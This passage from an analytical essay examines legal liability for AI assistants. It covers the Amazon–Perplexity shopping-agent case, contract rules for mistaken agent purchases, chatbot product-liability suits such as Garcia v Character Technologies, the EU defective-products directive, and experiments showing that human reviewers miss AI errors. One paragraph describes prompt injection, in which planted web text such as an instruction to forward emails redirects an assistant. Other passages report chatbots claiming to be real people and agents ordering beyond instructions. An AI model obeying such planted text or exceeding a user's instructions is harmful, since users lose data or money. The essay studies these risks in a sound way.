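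The ruling leaves *Power Ventures* in place. The court held that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not have to decide whether a customer's permission would have been enough. A developer that runs the browser on its own servers could still need Amazon's consent to buy the same goods for the same customer. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the decision to encourage developers to build agents that work through users' own devices. That would do little for privacy if the screenshots still went to the developer. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a Kansas judge treated letting an AI agent read local files as submitting them to an AI tool. Both rulings can be right, since a customer can send information to a company without giving it access to someone else's computers.

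The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to this act and this design, and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. In September it rejected Amazon's request to reconsider the ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers do contact Amazon's, the ruling will lose its main factual basis.

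### A helper with the password

People have long shared passwords with human helpers. A woman may order groceries through her elderly father's account, and most shops don't notice or mind. This comparison favours Perplexity on one important point, that customers who can't shop alone, or would prefer not to, should be able to get help.

Shops can tolerate human helpers partly because they can deal with a bad one. If the daughter makes fraudulent returns, the shop can identify her, refuse to serve her, ban her or sue her, and her father can ask somebody else to help. An AI assistant is harder to single out. Search Engine Journal reports that its visits often look the same as an ordinary browser's. The shop can sue the developer, which has more money than most individuals, but it cannot ban one misbehaving copy the way it would ban a person. When Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta,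 in September 2026, it turned away everyone who had sent Muse to the store, whether or not their copy had done anything wrong.

The daughter also sees her father's past orders and might gossip about them. Comet's assistant sends images of the customer's screen to a company that may receive them from many people, so a single leak could be far larger. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says it puts whatever a user shares into secure storage, where Muse can use it without seeing it.

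An assistant can also be easier to trick than a person. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text on a web page that the model mistakes for an instruction from its user. In August 2025, the browser company Brave described a flaw of this kind in Comet that let attackers reach data in other open tabs. A daughter who read "now forward your father's emails to this address" in a product review would ignore it. If one copy of an assistant obeys, every other copy that reads the review may do the same.

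A father can ask his daughter what is in the basket before she pays. A Comet user can also watch the screen, but the assistant can go through pages faster than most people would read them, and much of its appeal is that nobody has to watch. The user's direction, which was important to the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, may therefore be only one sentence typed at the start.

### Should the site have a veto?

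These differences give Amazon good reasons to want some control, but it also has commercial reasons. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements. One of Amazon's objections to Muse is that it bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. If every assistant needed the site's consent, a large retailer could admit only its own assistants, or those whose developers paid. A retailer has little reason to let independent assistants compare prices between shops, although this is one of the most useful things they can do.

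The effects would extend beyond shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity, points out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that depend on volunteers sharing access to their accounts. A platform with a veto could use the anti-hacking law to stop people investigating it. The Ninth Circuit also gave weight to customers' interests, finding that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

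Amazon responds that food delivery apps do not take orders for restaurants that have refused to take part, and that online travel agencies must likewise respect airlines' decisions. The comparison is reasonable for a service that stands between the business and the customer. It is weaker for Comet because a restaurant seldom asks a regular customer whether someone helped choose the meal, and Comet's users are in a similar position. They already have Amazon accounts and buy directly from Amazon.

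Amazon demands that AI agents identify themselves and that they stay away if it refuses them. The case for the first demand is much stronger, because a shop that knows which orders come from software can look for fraud or ask the customer to confirm an unusual order. But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block, so a developer that expects to be blocked has good reason not to identify its agent. A duty to identify AI agents would therefore be easier to defend if sites could not refuse them merely for competing with the site's own assistant.

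For now, Amazon can still use its contracts, since the Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. LinkedIn succeeded with a similar approach against hiQ, a company that collected data from its site. The Ninth Circuit had rejected LinkedIn's use of the anti-hacking law, but a trial judge later found that hiQ had broken the user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

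Perplexity may be able to argue that it never agreed to Amazon's terms. Its users did, and Amazon reminds people of this in the message it shows them when they try to shop with Muse. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what Perplexity's victory means for those users. A customer could lose an account, or in theory face a claim, for using a product whose developer was not liable. The Ninth Circuit wanted to protect users from prosecution, but its reasoning also makes them the obvious people for Amazon to pursue.

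### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Suppose a user asks her assistant to buy one pack of printer ink for no more than $60, and it orders ten packs for $540. Contract law, like the Ninth Circuit, starts by treating the software's actions as the user's own.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a person form a contract with a shop's program, and it also lets two programs form a contract with each other. Under the official commentary, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who employs it is generally responsible for the results. So the customer has a contract with the shop and owes it $540.

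The act's rule for errors probably will not help her. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program can cancel if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The rule sensibly protects someone who types 10 instead of 1 on a badly designed website, but here her own software made the mistake. The shop probably also displayed the order for review before payment, though only the assistant saw it.

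She could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which may release a buyer if the seller knew or should have known that the order was a mistake. An order for ten packs could easily come from a small office, so the shop had little reason to query it. It would have had more reason to query an order for a thousand packs from a home address. A shop that knew it was dealing with an AI agent might also have more reason to question a strange order, so an assistant that passes for a human may weaken its user's defence.

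The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting leads to a similar result. The UN's trade law commission adopted it in 2024 as a template, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. It also offers countries a provision for actions that the user could not reasonably have expected. The other party cannot rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. That provision would probably cover the thousand packs but not the ten.

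Many shops would take the ink back anyway. Customers in the UK and the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so many mistakes can be undone without deciding who was responsible. The US has no general equivalent. Even in Europe, the right excludes some of the purchases where mistakes cost most, such as flights and dated event tickets.

If a neighbour had bought the ink, the customer could ask the neighbour to pay for the other nine packs, but with an assistant she has to claim against the developer, whose terms may limit what it owes her. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a business that deploys an AI agent cannot call the harm unforeseeable when the agent exceeds its instructions, because published incidents have made such harm well known. The same should be true of a developer that sells an agent to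 the public. But courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses under negligence or product law, so her best claim is probably under the contract or consumer protection law.

The spread of consumer AI agents therefore doesn't change who owes the shop, but it weakens the reasons for leaving the loss with the user. The 1999 act was designed for human customers dealing with businesses' programs, and it gave those customers a way to undo their own mistakes. A customer who has an AI agent place the order may lose that protection, even though she has less control over the order. The developer, unlike the user, can inspect the model and correct the fault for later users.

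It makes sense for the shop to keep its contract, since it did nothing wrong, and for the developer to reimburse users when its assistant breaks a clear instruction. This need not be expensive. If one order in a thousand went wrong and the average loss was $50, reimbursement would cost five cents per order. Some users would falsely blame the assistant for purchases they regretted, but the developer could check most of these claims against a record of the user's instructions. The assistant could also show the item, quantity and total and wait for approval before paying. A customer who had approved ten packs would then have a much weaker claim to a refund.

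## Product: Garcia v Character Technologies and the EU directive on defective products

A developer can correct a fault in every copy of its assistant, which is a good reason to let people harmed by the fault claim directly against the developer. Product liability law allows such claims without a contract if the claimant can show that the assistant is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered all three points in a case about a chatbot app and the death of a 14-year-old boy.

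### The case against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with "Characters", including fictional people, celebrities and supposed therapists. He became attached to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one, and grew withdrawn. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He took his own life in February 2024.

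His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, as well as its two founders and Google. She complained about the content of the chats, some of which were sexual or touched on suicide, and about the app's design. The company did not check users' ages or let them filter out indecent material, and it gave the Characters human habits such as saying "Uhm". When users asked, many Characters insisted that they were real people.

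In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the claims. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed. As in *Mobley*, the judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

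### The app and the ideas in it

Florida's strict liability rule covers products, but the legal summary behind the rule gives only tangible examples, such as cars, water heaters and chairs. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Judge Conway looked at how other courts had treated intangible things. Some had refused to count the ideas in video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* as products, even when families blamed them for a death. But a Florida trial court had counted the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because the injured person claimed that the app had distracted the driver, not that any idea in it had caused harm.

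Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that the conversations may have harmed Setzer, but reasoned that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

The comparison with a physical product works well for some of those defects. An app for teenagers that has no age check is like a medicine bottle without a child-resistant cap. The company makes one design choice that affects every user, and a court can judge that choice without judging any conversation.

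The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the line is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and because designing an app is itself a form of expression. He is right about features such as the hesitant "Uhm", which is both a design choice and a way of portraying a character. His objection is much weaker for an age check, which works the same way whatever the Characters' messages contain. He also argued that a missing age check could not be a defect, because the US constitution bars the government from requiring such checks online. That bar is not absolute, since a month after Conway's ruling the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic sites.

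A different weakness of Conway's reasoning about cause is that it could turn any complaint about a chatbot's content into a complaint about its design, since no chatbot could produce any sentence without its design. A workable distinction between the two kinds of complaint needs some further test.

### Design, warnings and cause

A product has a design defect if it is unsafe even when made exactly as intended. US courts mostly use two tests: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a claim under the first test in *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which parents blame ChatGPT for their son's death.

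Consumer expectations are an awkward standard for AI assistants. People who know that assistants make things up may expect very little, so a bad reputation could in theory improve a developer's legal position. The alternative-design test avoids this problem, but the claimant has to identify a better design and usually needs an expert to explain it.

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. Under Florida law this claim fails if the claimant did not read the existing warnings or already knew of the risk, since a better warning would then have changed nothing. The defendants wanted Garcia to show that she habitually heeded such warnings. Conway held that it was enough for her to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger. Goldman asks whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning in it, and that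 would have been a fair question at trial.

Garcia would also have had to prove that the defects caused her son's death. His therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and the defendants could have argued that he would have died even if he had never used the app. Conway did not have to weigh that argument.

Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. The founders had worked on language models at Google before leaving to start the company, and Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and supplied the computing services it needed. Conway wrote that it would not be enough if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. Garcia had alleged much closer involvement, including that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Goldman fears that any company that lets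 others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they build, but the order does not go that far.

### Speech, and a settlement

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims. Conway agreed that they could rely on their users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The defendants had compared the Characters to computer-controlled figures in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected. Conway replied that the outcome depended on how chatbots resemble games, which the defendants had not explained. Games are protected because they communicate ideas, and she doubted whether any person chooses a message when a language model writes the reply.

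Free-speech advocates criticized this part of the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory, and a commentary from the think tank AEI argues that chatbots' output is speech. Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is who the speaker is. The critics may well be right, but this would not necessarily defeat every claim, since people can be liable for defamatory or fraudulent speech.

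Conway never returned to the question. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit. The companies also agreed in principle to settle with other families, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). FIRE points out that the defendants had no automatic right to appeal against Conway's ruling while the case continued. The settlement meant that no jury heard Garcia's evidence, and it removed the usual opportunity to appeal at the end of the case.

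### The ChatGPT cases

Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Chambers' practitioner guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents it as extending to AI the approach that courts had already taken to addictive features on social media. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open when the case settled, and finds that courts have adopted no general theory of when a chatbot is defective. Conway decided that design claims could go ahead as product claims, but her decision does not bind other judges.

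The largest test so far is in San Francisco, where a court brought together twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to agree with users. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is an order about which court should handle the lawsuits. Despite its title, it does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

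The group had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families say that OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that this choice is a defect. Their claim is harder to fit within Conway's line than a complaint about age checks, because the intimacy is largely in what the assistant writes.

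In April, a federal judge refused to halt another lawsuit, this one against OpenAI over two deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the ruling concerned overlap with a state court case, so it neither supports nor contradicts *Garcia*. A more direct test may come in Florida, where OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

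### Is a false sentence a defect?

Confident fabrication is a hard case for Conway's line. Suppose an assistant tells a patient to take four tablets of a medicine when the right number is one. The harm comes from a sentence, which suggests the claim is about content. But the developer's choices in training and testing the model also affected how likely that kind of sentence was.

Earlier rulings had held the makers of faulty aeronautical charts liable, but in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the information in a book as a product. Two people had become gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. The court distinguished the chart rulings because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be treated like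 the charts.

An assistant shares features with both. Like the encyclopedia, it gives its information in sentences that a reader can think about and doubt. But an author chose the encyclopedia's words, while nobody at the developer chose the answer "four tablets". The developer did choose how the model should behave when it lacked an answer, and that choice applies to millions of conversations.

A court could apply Conway's line by asking whether the claimant can describe the defect without objecting to an idea. "The assistant states doses without checking them against a drug database" describes a general weakness that a developer could correct without suppressing any opinion, whereas "The assistant wrote gloomily about Stoic philosophy" is a complaint about ideas. In the dosing case, a court would still have to read the answer to see that it was false, but whether a dose is correct is not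 a matter of opinion. On this test, a tendency to fabricate is closer to a design defect than to bad content.

The claimant would still need to show more than a single false answer, since every current model produces some. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, which is useful evidence that developers can reduce the problem. But a model that declines more questions may also withhold some correct answers, so a developer could argue that the safer design would be less useful overall. That argument is weak for questions about doses, because a patient whom the assistant sends to a pharmacist loses very little.

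Proving causation can be difficult even when a safer design exists. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to 4 in every 10,000 questions about doses, and checking a database would cut this to 1 in 10,000 without creating new errors. The check would prevent three in four dangerous answers, so if nothing else is known about an injured patient's question, there is a 75% chance that the defect caused her injury. That is enough in a civil case, where she must show that the defect more likely than not caused it. If the check would only cut the rate to 3 in 10,000, the chance falls to 25% and she would lose, even though the developer chose the worse design. In general, if the actual rate is *r* and the safer design's rate is *a*, the chance is (*r* − *a*)/*r*, which exceeds one half only when *r* is more than twice *a*. An expert could improve on this estimate by asking both designs the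 patient's exact question many times.

People have begun to file claims of this kind. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by parents who say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Nobody has yet proved either allegation.

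### An invented accusation: Walters v OpenAI

Two days before Conway's ruling, a state court in Georgia decided a claim based only on words. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which required him to show both a false statement of fact that damaged his reputation and some degree of fault by OpenAI.

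Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Inside Global Tech. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters also had not shown that the journalist believed the accusation.

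Walters also failed to prove fault. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that Cason refused to hold a developer automatically liable for everything its model makes up. He also reads the order as implying that a developer that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with "actual malice", which public figures who sue for defamation must generally prove. Actual malice means knowing that a statement was false or recklessly ignoring the possibility.

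The result makes sense for defamation, because an accusation that its only reader disbelieves does little harm to anyone's reputation. But it depends heavily on the reader. The journalist could compare the summary with the complaint, whereas a patient who asks about tablets may have nothing to compare the answer with. A warning that assistants make mistakes doesn't help her identify which answers are wrong.

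In product law, an adequate warning can defeat a claim for failure to warn, but it does not necessarily excuse an unsafe design. A manufacturer that sells a saw without a guard may be liable even if it warns users about the blade. OpenAI's warnings therefore helped it more against Walters than they would against the patient.

### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) answers some of the questions that American judges are still debating. It replaces rules from 1985 and, according to the European Parliament, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into their own law, and the old rules still apply to earlier products. Existing software can come under the new rules if it is changed so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

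The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be of little use in the EU. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

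But the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. This is close to Conway's distinction between an app and its ideas. The EU's Court of Justice had already made a similar distinction under the old rules in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have printed minutes. One reader who did so suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not one of a newspaper's essential characteristics.

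A developer will probably argue that a wrong dose from an assistant is like the horseradish column. The patient can reply that the newspaper worked properly as a newspaper, while an assistant exists to compose answers, so a tendency to invent them is a flaw in the software's performance. That seems the better reading, particularly because, under the recitals, a maker whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. But the directive does not expressly mention an assistant's answers, so the courts will have to settle the point.

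The list of harms is short. A person can claim for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work

If one of these harms occurs, the claimant can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages. Purely financial loss does not qualify, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy. The job applicants in *Mobley* would therefore have no claim under the directive, however faulty the screening software was. Companies cannot claim either, since only individuals have that right.

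### A product that never quite leaves the factory

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users. A companion app for teenagers would therefore have to meet a higher standard than a coding assistant for engineers. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

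Two of the circumstances are particularly relevant to AI. Courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects its safety, and when the product left the maker's control, which may be long after its sale. A company keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Nearly every assistant that runs on its developer's servers therefore remains under the developer's control.

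Makers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If a new version starts giving wrong doses, the developer cannot escape liability by pointing to the old version's good record. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

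Makers can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. The defence should rarely help with fabrications, because researchers and developers have known about them for years, but it might help with a new kind of failure.

### Getting hold of the evidence

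A patient who got a wrong answer from a model cannot see how the developer tested it. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The developer can also ask the court to order her to disclose evidence, which might include the rest of the chat.

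The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive provides several presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. If the claimant establishes a defect and the injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

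The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. They are a sensible response to the developer's greater knowledge of the product, but "excessively difficult" leaves judges a lot of discretion, and courts in different countries may apply it differently.

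### A wrong dose and a missed deadline

Suppose the patient who took four tablets lives in the EU and used a health assistant that its developer released in 2027. She spends three weeks in hospital and loses €5,000 in wages. She saved the chat, and her doctor confirms that the overdose made her ill.

If the court accepts that a wrong dose is a fault in the software, the rest of her claim is fairly strong. The directive covers her injury and the wages she lost because of it. The saved chat and the doctor's report should be enough for a disclosure order. If the developer's tests then show that the assistant often states doses without consulting any source, and that a database check would have prevented most of the errors, that would be good evidence of a defect. An overdose is the typical result of such a defect, so the court would presume the causal link. Even if the check would have prevented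 only one in four of the errors, the developer would have to rebut that presumption, whereas an American court might have rejected her claim.

The developer might succeed if its logs showed that she had typed the name of a different medicine. If she had ignored a clear instruction on the packet, the court could reduce her compensation. But the directive does not allow the developer to exclude or cap its liability in its terms.

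The tenant's assistant told her she had 28 days to appeal when she had 14. If the same thing happened in the EU and cost her €4,000, her claim under the directive would fail because she lost only money. The assistant would still be a product, and its fault might be the same as in the patient's case, a confident answer with no source behind it. Her evidence of causation might even be better than the patient's, since she relied on the answer when she filed on day 20.

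The limit exists partly because one wrong deadline could cost thousands of people money, and strict liability for all their losses might be very large and hard to insure. People can also protect themselves by contract against financial loss more easily than against injury. But much of the harm an assistant's bad advice can do is financial, so the directive leaves out many of the people such advice affects. The tenant would have to claim against the advice company that put the assistant on its website, for breach of contract or carelessness.

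### The withdrawn proposal

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue under national rules on fault. These rules can cover losses that the product directive leaves out, such as discrimination and, in some countries, purely financial loss. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did.

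The withdrawal matters most to people with claims like Mobley's, where the employer and the software company hold the evidence. Hiring software is on the EU's list of high-risk AI, so the disclosure rule would have applied to it. The tenant would probably have gained less, because an advice chatbot is less likely to count as high-risk and she would still have had to prove someone was at fault. Such claims now depend on the laws of the 27 member states.

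### Users who shape the answer

Treating an assistant as a product avoids several problems with the other legal analogies. A court need not ask what the assistant knew or intended, or whether anyone could punish it. The product analogy also suits faults that every copy shares. One set of test results can support thousands of claims, and a developer that has to pay them all has a strong reason to correct the fault.

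The comparison fits less well when the user helps to produce the harmful output. A saw without a guard is dangerous to everybody, but an assistant may answer the same question safely for one person and dangerously for another who phrased it differently or had been chatting for hours. Character.AI let users write their own Characters, although Garcia alleged that these still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. The directive's reference to foreseeable use partly addresses this problem, since a developer can predict that lonely teenagers will have long conversations. A developer can also predict that some users will try to trick the assistant, but it is less clear how much protection those users are entitled to expect.

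In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI also argues that it is not liable when criminals use factual information. An assistant that gives an accurate fact about a weapon has done its task correctly, unlike one that invents a dose, so a claimant has to argue that the assistant should have recognised the danger and refused. To decide that, the court must examine the whole conversation.

Frequent changes also make evidence harder to preserve. Investigators can examine a car after a crash, but the version of an assistant that gave the wrong dose in March may no longer be running in June. If the developer has deleted that version, nobody can put the patient's question to it again, and the directive requires the developer to disclose only evidence that it has. A court might treat the deletion as a failure to disclose and presume a defect, but the directive does not say what should happen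 if the developer deleted the version routinely, before anybody complained.

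## What oversight must supply where the analogies fail

Product law can make a developer pay after an assistant has harmed someone, but courts and regulators would rather have mistakes caught before they cause harm. They usually give that job to a person, such as the lawyer in *Ayinde*, the doctor in Utah or the solicitor at Garfield. This works only if people notice when an AI system is wrong, and recent experiments suggest that they often do not.

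### How often people catch the mistake

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

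Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. An obvious failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That comparison rests on few cases, and some defects were much harder to find than others.

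Doctors make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment is better evidence of how far people will follow bad advice than of how often they will receive it.

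Training does not seem to solve the problem. In a randomised trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI were given ChatGPT suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given correct suggestions. Neither group worked without AI, so part of that gap may be the benefit of good advice.

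Some evidence points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot blindly, but it is weak evidence of how they would have treated a wrong assessment.

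### Opening the source

These results support checking every item that a reviewer can compare with a source, such as a citation, dose, deadline or price. Checking only a sample would miss too many rare errors.

In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI models reviewed briefs that sometimes contained a wrong figure. All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews that had not. When the researchers told the models that 3% of drafts were faulty (the true rate was 30%), 29 of 40 reviews looked nothing up. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar problem in people, who often ran generic checks and never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect.

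English lawyers already have a duty to check every citation. If each one takes four minutes to find and read, a brief with 30 citations needs two hours of checking. That expense is trivial in a dispute over £89 million, but it could be more than a person with a small claim can justify.

Software can do part of the work of checking citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether five AI models could find errors planted in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, a model from 2025, found 84% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was 55%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false. It also needed about 15 steps per excerpt. An ordinary database search can show whether a case exists with less computation.

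Checking the assistant's work against sources cannot reveal what it left out. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. For routine work, a reviewer can use a list of what should be there, such as the facts that every debt claim must state, but no list will include an argument that nobody thought of.

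Some output, such as a diagnosis or a judgement about a job applicant, has no source to check it against. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several known remedies for over-reliance in such cases. Reviewers can record their own view before they see the AI's, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Their employer can limit their workload and audit a sample of the cases in which they agreed with the AI. Recording a view first probably takes the most time, because the reviewer must do much of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

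An employer could also plant a few known errors, as the experimenters did, to measure how many its reviewers catch. Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, as *Counting the Bandages* warns, so the real catch rate may be lower than the measured one.

### Responsible without being in control

A reviewer who misses an error is easy to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense, whereas the one in a car protects the driver.

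One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports focused on human error, although the plant's designers had not given the operators the information they needed and its managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters.

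Akber Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, fears that solicitors who use AI could become a "fuse", which absorbs the failure when the system is under strain but does not direct the current. A solicitor who signs work without the time or knowledge to question it is in that position.

Elish's case studies show that this can happen but not how often. The lawyers in *Ayinde* do not fit the pattern well, because they could have looked up every case for free. A solicitor whose firm expected her to approve 200 claims a day would fit it much better. Before blaming a reviewer, a court or regulator could ask whether that person had the time to check, the information to recognise an error and the authority to stop the work. If not, more of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

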